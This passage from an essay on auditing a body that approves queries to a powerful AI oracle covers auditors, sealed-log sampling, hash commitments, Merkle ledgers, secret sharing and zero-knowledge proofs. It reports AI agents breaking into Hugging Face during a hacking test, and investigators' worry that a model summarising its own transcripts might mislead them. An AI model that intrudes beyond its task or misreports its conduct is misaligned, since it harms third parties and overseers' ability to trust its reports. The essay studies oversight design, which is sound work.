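If the approval body hires its own auditors, it will probably choose friendly ones, and if it can dismiss them, even the unfriendly ones will hesitate to criticize it. It would be safer for institutions with different interests, such as a supreme court, the largest opposition party and an academy of sciences, to choose one auditor each. Each auditor could serve one long, non-renewable term, because an auditor who hopes for a second term has a reason to please whoever grants it. Their pay should come from a fund that neither the approval body nor the government of the day can cut.

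Auditors also have to choose which entries they read, without telling the body in advance. If the body's members choose, they will hand over the pathogen answer and the payment software flaw and withhold their own five queries. The full text of an entry won't always expose someone like the cousin who asked about a patent case, so auditors need the power to obtain brokers' records and question staff in private. They also need to know that nobody has rewritten an entry since the body sealed it, which cryptographic commitments can show.

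If a law fixes the form of the auditors' public statement, the body can't bargain over the wording of each report. Auditors should also be free to list what they asked for and didn't get, because a finding of no breach means little if they saw only a third of the file.

A dishonest body can ignore auditors whose only power is to write to it. Auditors might instead have the power to take a wrongly sealed entry to a court that can open it, and to suspend the body's use of the oracle until the court rules. Without a power like this, the loss L that a member faces on exposure shrinks to embarrassment over an entry the public can't read.

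### How many entries to read

Suppose the auditors have time for only 10 of the 40 sealed entries and draw them at random. They could draw C(40,10) different sets of ten, of which C(35,10) contain none of the 5 self-serving queries. The chance of reading at least one is therefore

1 − C(35,10)/C(40,10) = 0.783,

or about 78 percent. If the auditors recognize each self-serving entry they read 60 percent of the time, as in the earlier examples, their chance of catching at least one falls to 57 percent.

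The auditors are also more likely to find some abuse than to catch any one abuser. If five members each asked one improper query, each would know that the auditors had only a 25 percent chance of reading theirs. The table below uses the earlier figures for logging (0.95), recognition (0.60) and loss ($5 million), but replaces the chance of timely disclosure with the share of sealed entries that the auditors read.

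| Sealed entries read | Chance of reading at least one of the 5 | Chance of reading one particular query | Expected loss for a member with one query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 51% | 12.5% | $356,250 |
| 10 | 78% | 25% | $712,500 |
| 20 | 98% | 50% | $1,425,000 |
| 40 | 100% | 100% | $2,850,000 |

A member who stands to gain $1 million would go ahead if the auditors read 10 entries, but not if they read 15 or more. A body this size has only 40 entries a year, so its auditors should read them all. With thousands of sealed entries, they would have to sample. They could sample more heavily from entries about persuasion or from the members' own staff, as long as every entry had some chance of selection. Otherwise, members would file their private queries where the auditors never looked.

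### Leaks and capture

Every auditor is another person who might reveal a dangerous answer. If each of five auditors has a 1 percent chance of leaking something in a given year, and their leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 4.9 percent. Over ten years it reaches almost 40 percent. The nine members already know the same secrets, though, and at the same rate the chance that at least one of them leaks is 8.6 percent a year. Adding the auditors raises this to 13.1 percent.

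An auditor can also leak information without meaning to. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and reads confidential material for their developers, disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its public infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

The case for several auditors is that a dishonest body would need to capture them all, whether by bribes, threats or friendship. If there are five auditors and each has a 20 percent chance of being captured, independently, the chance that all five are captured is 0.2^5, or about 0.03 percent. This assumes that one honest auditor can publish without the others' agreement. If publishing requires a majority vote, the body needs to capture only three, and the probability rises to 5.8 percent.

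Independence matters even more. Suppose a minister can dismiss all five auditors, and with a probability of 10 percent uses that power to bring them all into line. Separate causes account for the rest of each auditor's 20 percent. If c is the probability of the shared cause and r is each auditor's chance of capture when the shared cause is absent, then

chance that all five are captured = c + (1 − c) × r^5.

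Here c is 0.1 and r is 1/9, which keeps each auditor's total at 20 percent. The answer is about 10 percent, more than 300 times the earlier figure. Appointing five more auditors would barely change it, because the minister could dismiss ten people as easily as five.

For the most dangerous entries, fewer readers may be better. With two auditors, the chance of the pathogen answer leaking would be 2 percent a year, and the chance of the body capturing both would be 4 percent if they were independent. Two auditors appointed by rival institutions could well be a better check than five appointed by the same minister.

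### Three bodies that read secrets for the public

Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, oversees phone tapping and other covert methods. Starmer (2025), as prime minister, told Parliament that this oversight covers more than 600 public authorities. Judicial commissioners must approve the most intrusive warrants in advance, and inspectors check the authorities' files afterwards. The commissioner's office (IPCO) reports in *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner's 2023 Annual Report* that authorities received just under 360,000 authorisations in 2023 and that inspectors carried out 386 inspections.

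The prime minister appoints the judicial commissioners for three-year terms, and IPCO (2025) announced further terms for three of them. A commissioner who wants another term therefore has some reason to avoid annoying the government. But dismissing one mid-term normally takes a vote of both Houses of Parliament, which protects the commissioners far better than a promise of independence would.

The commissioner reports to the prime minister, who lays the report before Parliament and may leave out passages on security grounds. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2024* describes a generally strong culture of compliance. The judges refused few applications in 2023, which IPCO took as a sign of careful applicants and rigorous review. That may be right, but lax judges would also refuse few applications. For an oracle, a court could test the auditors by planting a few improper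 entries in the sealed log and checking whether they report them.

British law also requires the commissioner to tell people when an authority's serious error has harmed them, if doing so is in the public interest. IPCO recorded eight determinations on serious errors in 2018, after which the commissioner told the people affected that they could seek redress from a tribunal. An oracle's auditors could tell an opposition party that the body had refused the party's question for an improper reason. They would have to be quick if an election was near, but the commissioner's report for 2023 appeared only in 2025, with an apology for the delay.

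The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves surveillance in secret, normally hears only the government's side. Under a 2015 law, it keeps a list of cleared outside advisers and is supposed to call on one when a case raises a new or significant question of law, unless it finds that inappropriate. In 2018, advisers argued that the FBI's rules for searching intercepted messages broke the law, and the court largely agreed. But the court decides when to call advisers and what they see, and they have no right of appeal. Their role is closer to that of a defence lawyer for the absent public than to that of an auditor, and nobody has asked them to search old files for abuses.

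The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board comes closer to a standing auditor. Its five members can read classified files on counterterrorism programmes and publish their conclusions, but they can only recommend changes. In January 2025, the White House dismissed all three Democratic members. That left one member, two short of a quorum, so the board could no longer open new investigations or issue reports in its own name. This is probably why its 2026 account of the FBI's searches was a staff report. A federal judge ruled that the government had unlawfully dismissed the two members who sued, but an appeals court suspended the ruling weeks later.

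The law gave the members fixed terms but didn't clearly bar the president from cutting them short, so nobody had to bribe or threaten the members one at a time. An approval body with friends in government would look for the same gap.

### Outside reviewers at AI companies

AI developers already let outsiders read material that they keep from the public. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is an early example. Anthropic had argued that its models were very unlikely to take actions that would contribute to a later catastrophe, and gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of that argument. When Anthropic wrote a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) again read the unredacted version and assessed the redactions against four criteria. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on five passages missing from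 the public version of another report, and on Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, also states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes it. Readers can't see the redacted material, but they know whether someone who has seen it thinks it matters. An oracle's auditors could publish a similar statement about each redacted entry.

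A more difficult job followed in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while taking a hacking test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined what the agents had done and why. OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover and agreed with the investigators on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested. The quality of OpenAI's own investigation was out of scope.

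The investigators' experience shows why auditors shouldn't let the party they are auditing choose their sample. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts of the agents' work, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied more, bringing the total to about 1,300. To see what was still missing, they drew 100 messages at random from the agents' shared message board and looked for the source of each in the transcripts. They concluded that the agents covered by the transcripts had produced well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. Auditors of a query log could similarly draw delivery receipts at random and look for the matching log entries.

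The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and most of the transcripts were extremely long. They handed much of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. The agents made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time, and Wijk and colleagues couldn't rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading. An oracle's auditors should not let the oracle summarize its own sealed log unless they can check the summaries by hand.

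METR took no payment for this work but accepted about $400,000 in free computing credits. OpenAI could redact any non-public information and allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues stood by their conclusions, but acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some judgement calls during drafting and redaction. An unpaid auditor who needs to be invited back is in much the same position as a paid one who needs reappointment.

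In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun receiving this access and would publish its results. Anthropic also engaged SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic wants evaluators to have no shares in the company they evaluate and no financial dependence on it. Yet Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators had published an open letter opposing significant business ties of this kind.

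OpenAI has moved more slowly. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They can see some of what OpenAI's own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The first engagements are short. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months.

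OpenAI keeps a good deal of control over its assessors. In many cases it approves each member of an assessor's team and chooses which employees they may speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organization has sued OpenAI.) Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. It also quotes a researcher who says no assessor can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to meet other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

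Employees may be reluctant to talk to auditors. In October, OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Either way, their former colleagues now have a reason to keep quiet. A clerk who noticed a private query by a member of the approval body would need legal protection before telling an auditor.

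Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilot in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, since nobody forced OpenAI to run it, but argues that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. On the reported terms, he is right. Apollo did secure the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can discount its findings where necessary. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). That delay makes sense for a security flaw, but a dishonest approval body could use it to destroy evidence.

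All of this work concerns how AI models behave and how well their developers guard against failures. The assessors' announced tasks don't include checking whether a company's leaders use its best model for private advantage, which would be the main task of an oracle's auditors.

### Keeping the dangerous data somewhere else

An approval body that stores its own sealed entries can delay or obstruct anyone trying to read them. A separate custodian would make this harder, and biologists have recently set one up. Microsoft researchers found that AI protein-design tools could alter toxins such as ricin so that DNA manufacturers' screening systems no longer recognized them. They worked confidentially with manufacturers and biosecurity organizations for ten months to improve the screening, and published the study in *Science* in October 2025.

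The full data could have helped someone evade the screening, so the researchers placed it with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the procedure. IBBIS holds the material in tiers, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software. Scientists who want access state their identity, employer and purpose, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Approved applicants sign agreements that include a confidentiality requirement. The rules allow material to be declassified when the risk falls and provide for another organization to take over if IBBIS closes.

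*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) recommends a similar approach for software that could help someone design a pathogen. It sorts tools into four levels of risk and would release only the lowest level to everyone. For the others, a developer can keep the tool on its own computers and give approved people remote access, so it can monitor use and apply less stringent checks to each user. A custodian of sealed log entries could likewise have auditors read them on a terminal that records what they open and prevents copying. This would limit how much an auditor could leak, though an auditor could still memorize something short, such as the names of three substations.

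The IBBIS committee judges whether a reader is safe, and it has no reason to doubt the honesty of the scientists who deposited the data. Microsoft wanted qualified people to see its results, whereas a dishonest approval body would deposit as little as it could. A law would therefore have to require the body to send each entry to the custodian as it is sealed, before the members know which entries the auditors will ask for. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the programme in perpetuity, and a legislature could fund an oracle's custodian and auditors in the same way, so that nobody could take the money back after an unwelcome report.

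## Cryptographic commitments to sealed entries

An auditor who reads a sealed entry two years after the query can't tell from the text whether someone rewrote it last week. If a newspaper started asking about the member's cousin and the patent case, the approval body could replace that question with a routine one about court fees before the auditors arrived. A cryptographic commitment makes the swap detectable because the body publishes a short string when it seals the entry, and the string matches only that exact text.

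### Hashes, and why they need a random value

A hash function is a public procedure that turns a document of any length into a fixed-length string called its hash. SHA3-512, for example, gives 512 binary digits, usually written as 128 characters. The same document always gives the same hash, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown document from its hash, or to find two documents with the same hash.

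To commit to an entry m, the body picks a long random number r and publishes

c = H(r ‖ m),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means writing one thing after the other. It keeps r and m secret. To open the entry later, it releases both, and anyone can compute the hash and compare it with c.

The commitment is hiding if c gives a reader no practical help in working out m. It is binding if the body can't find a different r and m that produce the same c. The rules should fix the length of r, say at 256 bits, because otherwise the body could claim that the first words of an entry were the end of the random number. To cheat, a member would have to prepare a true entry and an innocent one with the same hash. With SHA3-512, that takes about 2^256 attempts, far more than any computer could make.

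Without r, the commitment may hide nothing. Suppose the log shows that the finance ministry asked a yes-or-no question on 9 May, and the body publishes only H(m). A currency trader guesses that the question was whether the central bank would devalue before July. The trader writes the entry in the log's standard format, once with "yes" and once with "no", and hashes both. If either hash matches, the trader knows the question and the answer. Testing 100,000 candidate questions would take only 200,000 hashes, which a laptop can easily compute. An oracle limited to 1,024 permitted answers would be little safer. With r in the hash, the trader would also have to guess a number with 2^256 possible values.

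Each entry needs its own r, or opening one entry would let readers test guesses about all the others. *MemMark* (2026), a design for tracing changes to an AI agent's memory, puts a single-use number of this kind into every commitment. The body could also commit to each field separately, much as *Mandato* (2026), a system for recording AI agents' actions, does with sensitive values. It could then open the list of recipients and keep the answer sealed. Each field would need its own random value, because a name is much easier to guess than a whole entry.

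A commitment still reveals that an entry exists. The body could add dummy commitments to hide how many entries are real, but its members could then pass off their own private queries as dummies.

### A ledger that nobody can quietly rewrite

The body might delete an awkward commitment from its website. Readers could guard against this by saving every hash, but the hashes for a year's 1,000 entries come to 128,000 characters. A Merkle tree condenses the whole list into one hash. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies such a tree for public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, and notes that the same mechanism could log any kind of data.

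For a ledger of four commitments, c₁ to c₄, the calculation is:

- h₁ = H(0 ‖ c₁), with h₂, h₃ and h₄ computed in the same way
- h₁₂ = H(1 ‖ h₁ ‖ h₂)
- h₃₄ = H(1 ‖ h₃ ‖ h₄)
- root = H(1 ‖ h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)

The 0 and 1 at the front stop anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry. The body publishes the root.

Suppose a veterinary laboratory holds c₃, the commitment to its own query, and wants to check that the ledger contains it. The body sends the laboratory h₄ and h₁₂, which together form an inclusion proof. The laboratory then:

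1. computes h₃ from c₃
2. combines h₃ with h₄ to get h₃₄
3. combines h₁₂ with h₃₄ and compares the result with the published root.

If the two match, c₃ is in the ledger. For 1,000 entries, the proof needs at most ten hashes. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which the proof for a log of 80 million events was only 3 kilobytes.

A similar proof shows that the body has only added entries. When the ledger grows from four commitments to seven, the new root is

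new root = H(1 ‖ old root ‖ h₅₆₇),

where h₅₆₇ is the combined hash of the three additions. Anyone who saved the old root can ask for h₅₆₇ and repeat the calculation. If the body had altered or removed c₂ in the meantime, it could not find any h₅₆₇ that made the old root fit. Ledgers of other sizes may need a few more hashes, but never more than 11 for 1,000 entries. The body can still tamper with its own copy, so the method depends on somebody else having kept an old root.

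### Witnesses against a split view

Laurie and colleagues warn that a dishonest log operator can get around these checks by showing different people different versions of the log, which security researchers call a split view. An approval body could give the auditors a ledger in which entry 17 commits to the real question about the patent case, and give the public one in which it commits to a question about court fees. Each ledger would remain consistent as it grew. When the body opened entry 17 three years later, the public would see the question about court fees, and its hash would match the one in their ledger.

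The auditors and the public could catch this by comparing roots, provided the body doesn't carry their messages. *Fortress* (2026) describes how an operator who controls the channel between two users can alter what each tells the other, so that neither notices the discrepancy. Printing the root in a newspaper every Friday would be enough to prevent this. *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) formally proves that users can also defeat split views by sharing the roots they have seen, unless the operator can break the hash function or the log's other guarantees.

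Witnesses make the comparison routine. A witness is an independent organization that remembers the last root it signed and signs a new one only after checking that entries have only been added to the ledger. Readers reject any root with too few signatures. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that one witness is enough to show that a ledger is append-only, but catching a split view takes several witnesses and a rule on how many must sign.

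Suppose there are M witnesses, readers require q signatures, and f of the witnesses are dishonest. To get two conflicting roots accepted, the body needs 2q signatures. An honest witness will sign only one of the two roots and a dishonest one may sign both, so the body can collect at most M + f. A split view is therefore impossible if

2q > M + f.

With nine witnesses and a simple majority of five, the body needs to corrupt only one witness. If readers require seven signatures, it needs to corrupt five, but the ledger would then halt if three witnesses went offline.

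Large numbers of witnesses are technically feasible. Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015), in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, collected signatures from 8,000 simulated witnesses in about two seconds. Finding independent witnesses is harder. transparency.dev reports 15 witness devices held by trusted custodians, but acknowledges that the network relies on a single team's reputation. The 15 may therefore amount to fewer independent witnesses than their number suggests.

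An approval body could ask foreign universities, newspapers and the opposition party to act as witnesses. They would see only hashes, so adding more witnesses wouldn't make a leak of the pathogen answer more likely, as adding auditors would. They can't judge what an entry contains, but Syta and colleagues point out that they can refuse to sign a date that is far from the one on their own clocks. A ledger without witnesses offers much less, and *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) calls its own witness-free log of AI decisions a "local evidence mechanism".

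*VCT* (2026), a system for verifying transcripts of conversations with language models, keeps users' records out of a single global log because the conversations are private. An approval body has a much weaker claim to that kind of privacy, and a single public ledger lets everyone count its sealed entries.

### Anthropic's ledger of software flaws

Anthropic already publishes cryptographic commitments to dangerous findings by an AI system. In April 2026, its researchers announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious software flaws. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) published 15 hashes of reports and attack programs that they couldn't yet release. They promised to publish the file behind each hash within 135 days of reporting the flaw. They added that the hashes proved nothing about the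 files' contents, which "could be empty". Anyone can rule out empty files with the currency trader's trick, since the hash of an empty file matches none of the 15. A random r would have prevented this check.

A standing ledger followed in May. It had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026, according to Anthropic (2026). By then Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of 629 that the projects had patched. Claude had produced 37,966 candidate findings in all, so the ledger covers about a fifth of them. Many of the others may be false alarms, but outsiders have no hashes to check them with. What outsiders can check about a finding depends on how far its staged disclosure has gone.

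| Stage | What the ledger shows | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Before Anthropic tells the maintainers | The hash and a commitment date | That the hash stays on the list |
| After Anthropic tells them | Also the status, severity ratings and discovery date | Roughly how long the finding has stayed closed |
| After the disclosure window closes | Also the project, the type of bug and the committed document | That the document matches the hash |
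| If Anthropic withdraws it before opening | The hash and commitment date, struck through | That a commitment once existed |

To verify an opened finding, a reader downloads the committed document, computes its SHA-3-512 hash and compares the result with the ledger. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) specifies the document's format exactly, including the order of the fields, because even a stray space would change the hash. The document describes the flaw, where it is and how to reproduce it. It includes only a hash of the program that demonstrates the attack, so Anthropic can open the finding without releasing the program and still can't substitute a different one later. If an outside firm has since changed the finding's severity rating, the site shows the old rating beside the new one.

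The comparison is most useful if the reader saved the hash before Anthropic unsealed the finding. If the reader gets both from the same website at the same time, a match shows only that the finding and the hash are consistent with each other.

The dates are weak evidence. Anthropic warns that the commitment date comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. This wording is more modest and more accurate than that in a mirror copy of the May dashboard, where Anthropic described the hashes as a way to prove the commitment date. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), an analysis for VulnCheck, found that the ledger had received only two bulk updates by late summer. The stated reveal dates did not match the days findings appeared.

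Outsiders can supply more reliable dates. On 23 May, Coopersmith (2026) posted the dashboard's totals to a public mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, so Anthropic could not later claim different totals for that week without someone noticing. Saved copies of the hashes would do the same for individual findings. The flaw that VulnCheck couldn't find on the ledger in June is on the November dashboard, and a copy from June could show whether its hash was already there. In *Mandato*'s design, an outside authority timestamps each batch of records.

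The committed fields that Anthropic lists include no random value. This is probably harmless for software flaws, because nobody is likely to guess a long technical description word for word. But an approval body that used the same format for yes-or-no questions would reveal its answers, because anyone could check both possible answers against the commitment.

Withdrawals could also be a loophole. If Anthropic edits a finding's details, the finding gets a new hash and a new entry, and the ledger marks the old commitment as withdrawn. The old text may then never be opened. Garrity counted 245 withdrawn findings and 202 fixed ones. Anthropic has ordinary reasons to withdraw findings, such as learning that someone had already reported the flaw. But a dishonest approval body could commit to a true entry, withdraw it as "edited" and later open only the new version. An oracle's rules should therefore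 require the approval body to open withdrawn entries on their original date.

Anthropic can close a finding again after publication, in which case the site keeps the hash and identifiers but withholds the report and the committed document. This makes sense if something dangerous was published by mistake, although anyone who already downloaded the document can still check it against the hash. An approval body with the same power could withdraw an embarrassing entry within the hour, so outsiders would need to copy each entry as soon as it was published.

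The ledger does make delay easy to see. In June, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* used it to count ten findings that were still sealed after the 90-day disclosure window, with 168 more due to reach that age within a month. Anthropic's policy allows extensions, so these weren't necessarily broken promises.

### What a matching hash proves

If an independent party saved a commitment in time, a matching document proves that nobody has altered the entry since. If the body refuses to open an entry that is due, the unopened commitment stays publicly visible on the ledger. These guarantees are useful, but they wouldn't have helped the widows in *Reynolds*, who never claimed that the Air Force had rewritten the accident report.

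A commitment doesn't prove that the entry was true when the body sealed it. If a clerk records the agriculture ministry as the asker instead of a member's cousin, the hash preserves the lie. That has some value, because the body can't credibly claim it recorded something else when a delivery receipt turns up with the cousin's name on it.

It also doesn't prove that the query was legitimate. In the running example, the hashes of the members' five private queries look like those of the 35 rightly sealed ones. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* separates checks on how the operator runs a log from the search for wrongdoing in its entries, and warns that people often skip one check because they believe the others have verified the log. A government could easily encourage the same mistake by announcing that cryptographers had verified every entry.

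The ledger may also hold another record of the same query besides the matching document. The body could commit to a true version and an innocent one as separate entries, then open the innocent one and dismiss the other as a clerical error. Auditors could catch this if they had the right to open every commitment. But a query that the body never logged would have no hash, so auditors could not learn about it from the ledger.

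### Who can force an opening

The body can also claim to have lost r, and then nobody can verify whatever text it produces. A fine for failing to open an entry would have to be large. With the earlier figures of a 60 percent chance of recognition and a $5 million loss, opening a dishonest entry costs the member $3 million on average, so the member does better by "losing" r if the member's penalty for that is under $3 million.

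It is safer for other people to hold the means of opening the commitment. The body could encrypt r and m, deposit the encrypted file with a custodian, and split the key among n trustees using a method Adi Shamir published in 1979. Any k of the trustees can rebuild the key, while fewer than k learn nothing about it.

For a threshold of three, a computer picks a random parabola whose height at x = 0 is the key, and gives each trustee its height at another point. Three points determine a parabola, but two are compatible with every possible key. The arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by a prime number. With the prime 97 and a key of 42, the parabola might be

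f(x) = 42 + 7x + 11x² (mod 97).

Five trustees would receive f(1) = 60, f(2) = 3, f(3) = 65, f(4) = 52 and f(5) = 61. The first three can recover the key by computing

f(0) = 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3) = 180 − 9 + 65 = 236,

which leaves a remainder of 42. Other groups of three use different multipliers, and real keys use enormously larger primes.

The choice of threshold trades leaks against obstruction. Suppose that each of five trustees has a 1 percent chance per year of leaking a share and a 20 percent chance of being under the body's control and refusing to help, the figures used earlier for auditors. If the trustees are independent, the chances are:

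| Shares needed | Chance of a leak that opens the entry, per year | Chance that the body can block an opening |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 0.001% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 0.000005% | 26% |

On these invented figures, two shares would suit most entries, and three might be better for the pathogen answer.

Because the trustees can't read an entry before deciding whether to open it, they need a rule to follow. For example, they could open each entry when its seal expires unless a court extends the seal, and open it earlier if a court orders them to after an auditor's complaint. Unlike a time lock, this arrangement lets a court postpone an opening.

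As with a time lock, the body could still encrypt a blank page. The trustees would discover the mismatch with c when they opened the file, but the real entry might be gone by then. A cleared auditor should therefore check on the day of sealing that the trustees' shares unlock the file and that its contents match c. If an entry is too dangerous for even one more person to read, a zero-knowledge proof could replace the auditor's check of the contents.

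## Proving facts about a sealed entry without opening it

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. An approval body could use one to show that the encrypted file it left with its trustees contains the entry behind the commitment c, without an auditor having to read the entry. The same technique can show that the body followed some of its own rules.

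### Six approvals out of nine

Suppose the rules require six of the nine members to approve a query. For one sealed entry, the body wants to hide which members voted yes, because someone might threaten them to get the answer. It therefore has to prove only that the query has at least six valid approvals.

Each member has a secret number x and publishes y = g^x mod p, where g and p are fixed public numbers. If p is large enough, nobody can work out x from y in practice. Members approve a query by proving that they know their own x. Claus Schnorr published a simple way to do this in 1989:

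1. The member picks a random number k and sends t = g^k mod p.
2. The checker replies with a random number e, the challenge.
3. The member sends s = k + ex (mod q), where q is the number of steps after which the powers of g repeat.
4. The checker accepts if g^s = t × y^e (mod p).

With p = 23, g = 2 and q = 11, a member whose secret is x = 7 has y = 13. If the member picks k = 4, then t = 16. If the challenge is 3, the answer is s = 4 + 21 = 25, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 11. The checker computes 2^3 = 8 and 16 × 13^3, which also leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 23.

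Someone who doesn't know x can prepare for only one challenge, because anyone who could correctly answer two different challenges with the same t could calculate x from the answers. In this example a cheat would succeed once in 11 tries, and with a realistic q practically never. The exchange reveals nothing about x, because anyone could produce an identical-looking exchange by choosing e and s first and working backwards to t. It therefore convinces only a checker who knows that t came before e. Members can do without a live checker by computing the challenge as a hash of t and the query's commitment c, which also ties the approval to that query.

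In 1994 Ronald Cramer, Ivan Damgård and Berry Schoenmakers extended the method to groups. The six members who approve produce nine exchanges, six real and three faked by working backwards. The nine challenges and the hash must all lie on one cubic curve, and four points determine a cubic. The members choose the challenges for the three fakes, which fix the curve together with the hash. The other six challenges are then read off the curve, and only people who know the secrets can answer them. With five approvals, the members would have to fake four exchanges. Those four challenges would fix the curve before anyone knew the hash, and the hash would almost certainly not lie on it. A reader can't tell which three of the nine exchanges are fake.

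If the body is willing to name the six, the six can sign c with ordinary digital signatures, which is much simpler. Zero-knowledge proofs are more useful for statements about the sealed text. General-purpose systems can prove that a known program produced a certain output from a hidden input. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, an account by the security company Trail of Bits of a case described below, gives the example of a program that adds two private numbers. The proof shows that the output was 5, but not whether the inputs were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. An approval body could run a program that compares an entry's recipients with a register of companies in which members and their families hold shares, and prove that the program found no match. The body couldn't have produced that proof for the grid entry if the register had listed Northline under the member's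 brother.

### Counting sealed queries without pooling records

Multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a joint result from private data without showing each other the data. A single body with a single log can count its entries without it. But suppose three panels, for biology, software and finance, approve queries for the same oracle, and each keeps its own sealed entries. The public wants to know how many sealed queries came from each ministry. The panels are willing to publish the combined totals, but the biology panel doesn't want anyone to learn whether the defence ministry has queried it.

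Suppose the three panels' counts for the defence ministry are 3, 0 and 4. Each panel splits its count into three random-looking shares that add up to the count when only the last two digits of the sum are kept. It keeps one share and sends one to each of the other panels.

| | Count | Biology panel receives | Software panel receives | Finance panel receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From biology | 3 | 61 | 17 | 25 |
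| From software | 0 | 48 | 90 | 62 |
| From finance | 4 | 12 | 75 | 17 |
| Sum, last two digits | | 21 | 82 | 4 |

Each panel publishes the sum of the shares it received. The three sums add up to 107, and the last two digits give the total, 7. No one can work out a panel's count from a single share. Two panels that shared their counts with each other could subtract them from 7 to learn the third panel's count, but they could do that with any published total.

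The method keeps the inputs secret but doesn't verify them, so a panel could enter 0 instead of 3. To prevent this, each panel could prove in zero knowledge that its count matches the sealed commitments on its ledger.

*STAR* (2019) is a design for running statistical tests on confidential data that combines multi-party computation with a tamper-proof ledger. Its servers must act together to reveal a result, and every test goes on a public record when they decrypt its result. A similar record would be useful for an oracle's totals because it would let outsiders count the releases, each of which weakens the protection that random noise gives individual entries.

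### AUDIT and the honest judge

In 2018 Frankle and colleagues combined these methods in AUDIT, their system for secret surveillance orders in American courts. According to MIT News' *Holding law-enforcement accountable for electronic surveillance*, a judge who issues a secret order would post a commitment to it on a public ledger, and a law enforcement agency would do the same when it secretly requests data from a company.

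The agency also posts a zero-knowledge proof that it requested only what the order allows. For example, if an order covers one Amazon customer's records, the agency can prove, without naming the customer, that it requested no one else's.

The courts use multi-party computation for totals, such as how many judges issued more than 100 orders in the past year. MIT News reports that existing methods would have been too slow for hundreds of federal judges, so the team built a variant around the hierarchy of lower and higher courts. The hierarchy reduces the number of shares judges have to send. For example, 900 judges would send 809,100 shares if each sent one to every other judge, but only 10,800 if each sent one to each of 12 higher courts.

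Researchers at New Mexico State University built SAMPL, a related system that also checks surveillance requests against sealed orders, and tested it on four desktop computers with invented data on 500 people. According to *Keeping Government Out of Your Business* in Communications of the ACM, each check took less than two seconds, and the time grew in proportion to the number of people under surveillance. At that speed, an approval body with 1,000 queries a year could check them all in about half an hour. SAMPL's main weakness is that unplanned checks, such as a keyword search, risk a leak. An oracle's auditors would often need unplanned checks, because they may not think to ask about a member's cousin until they have seen something odd.

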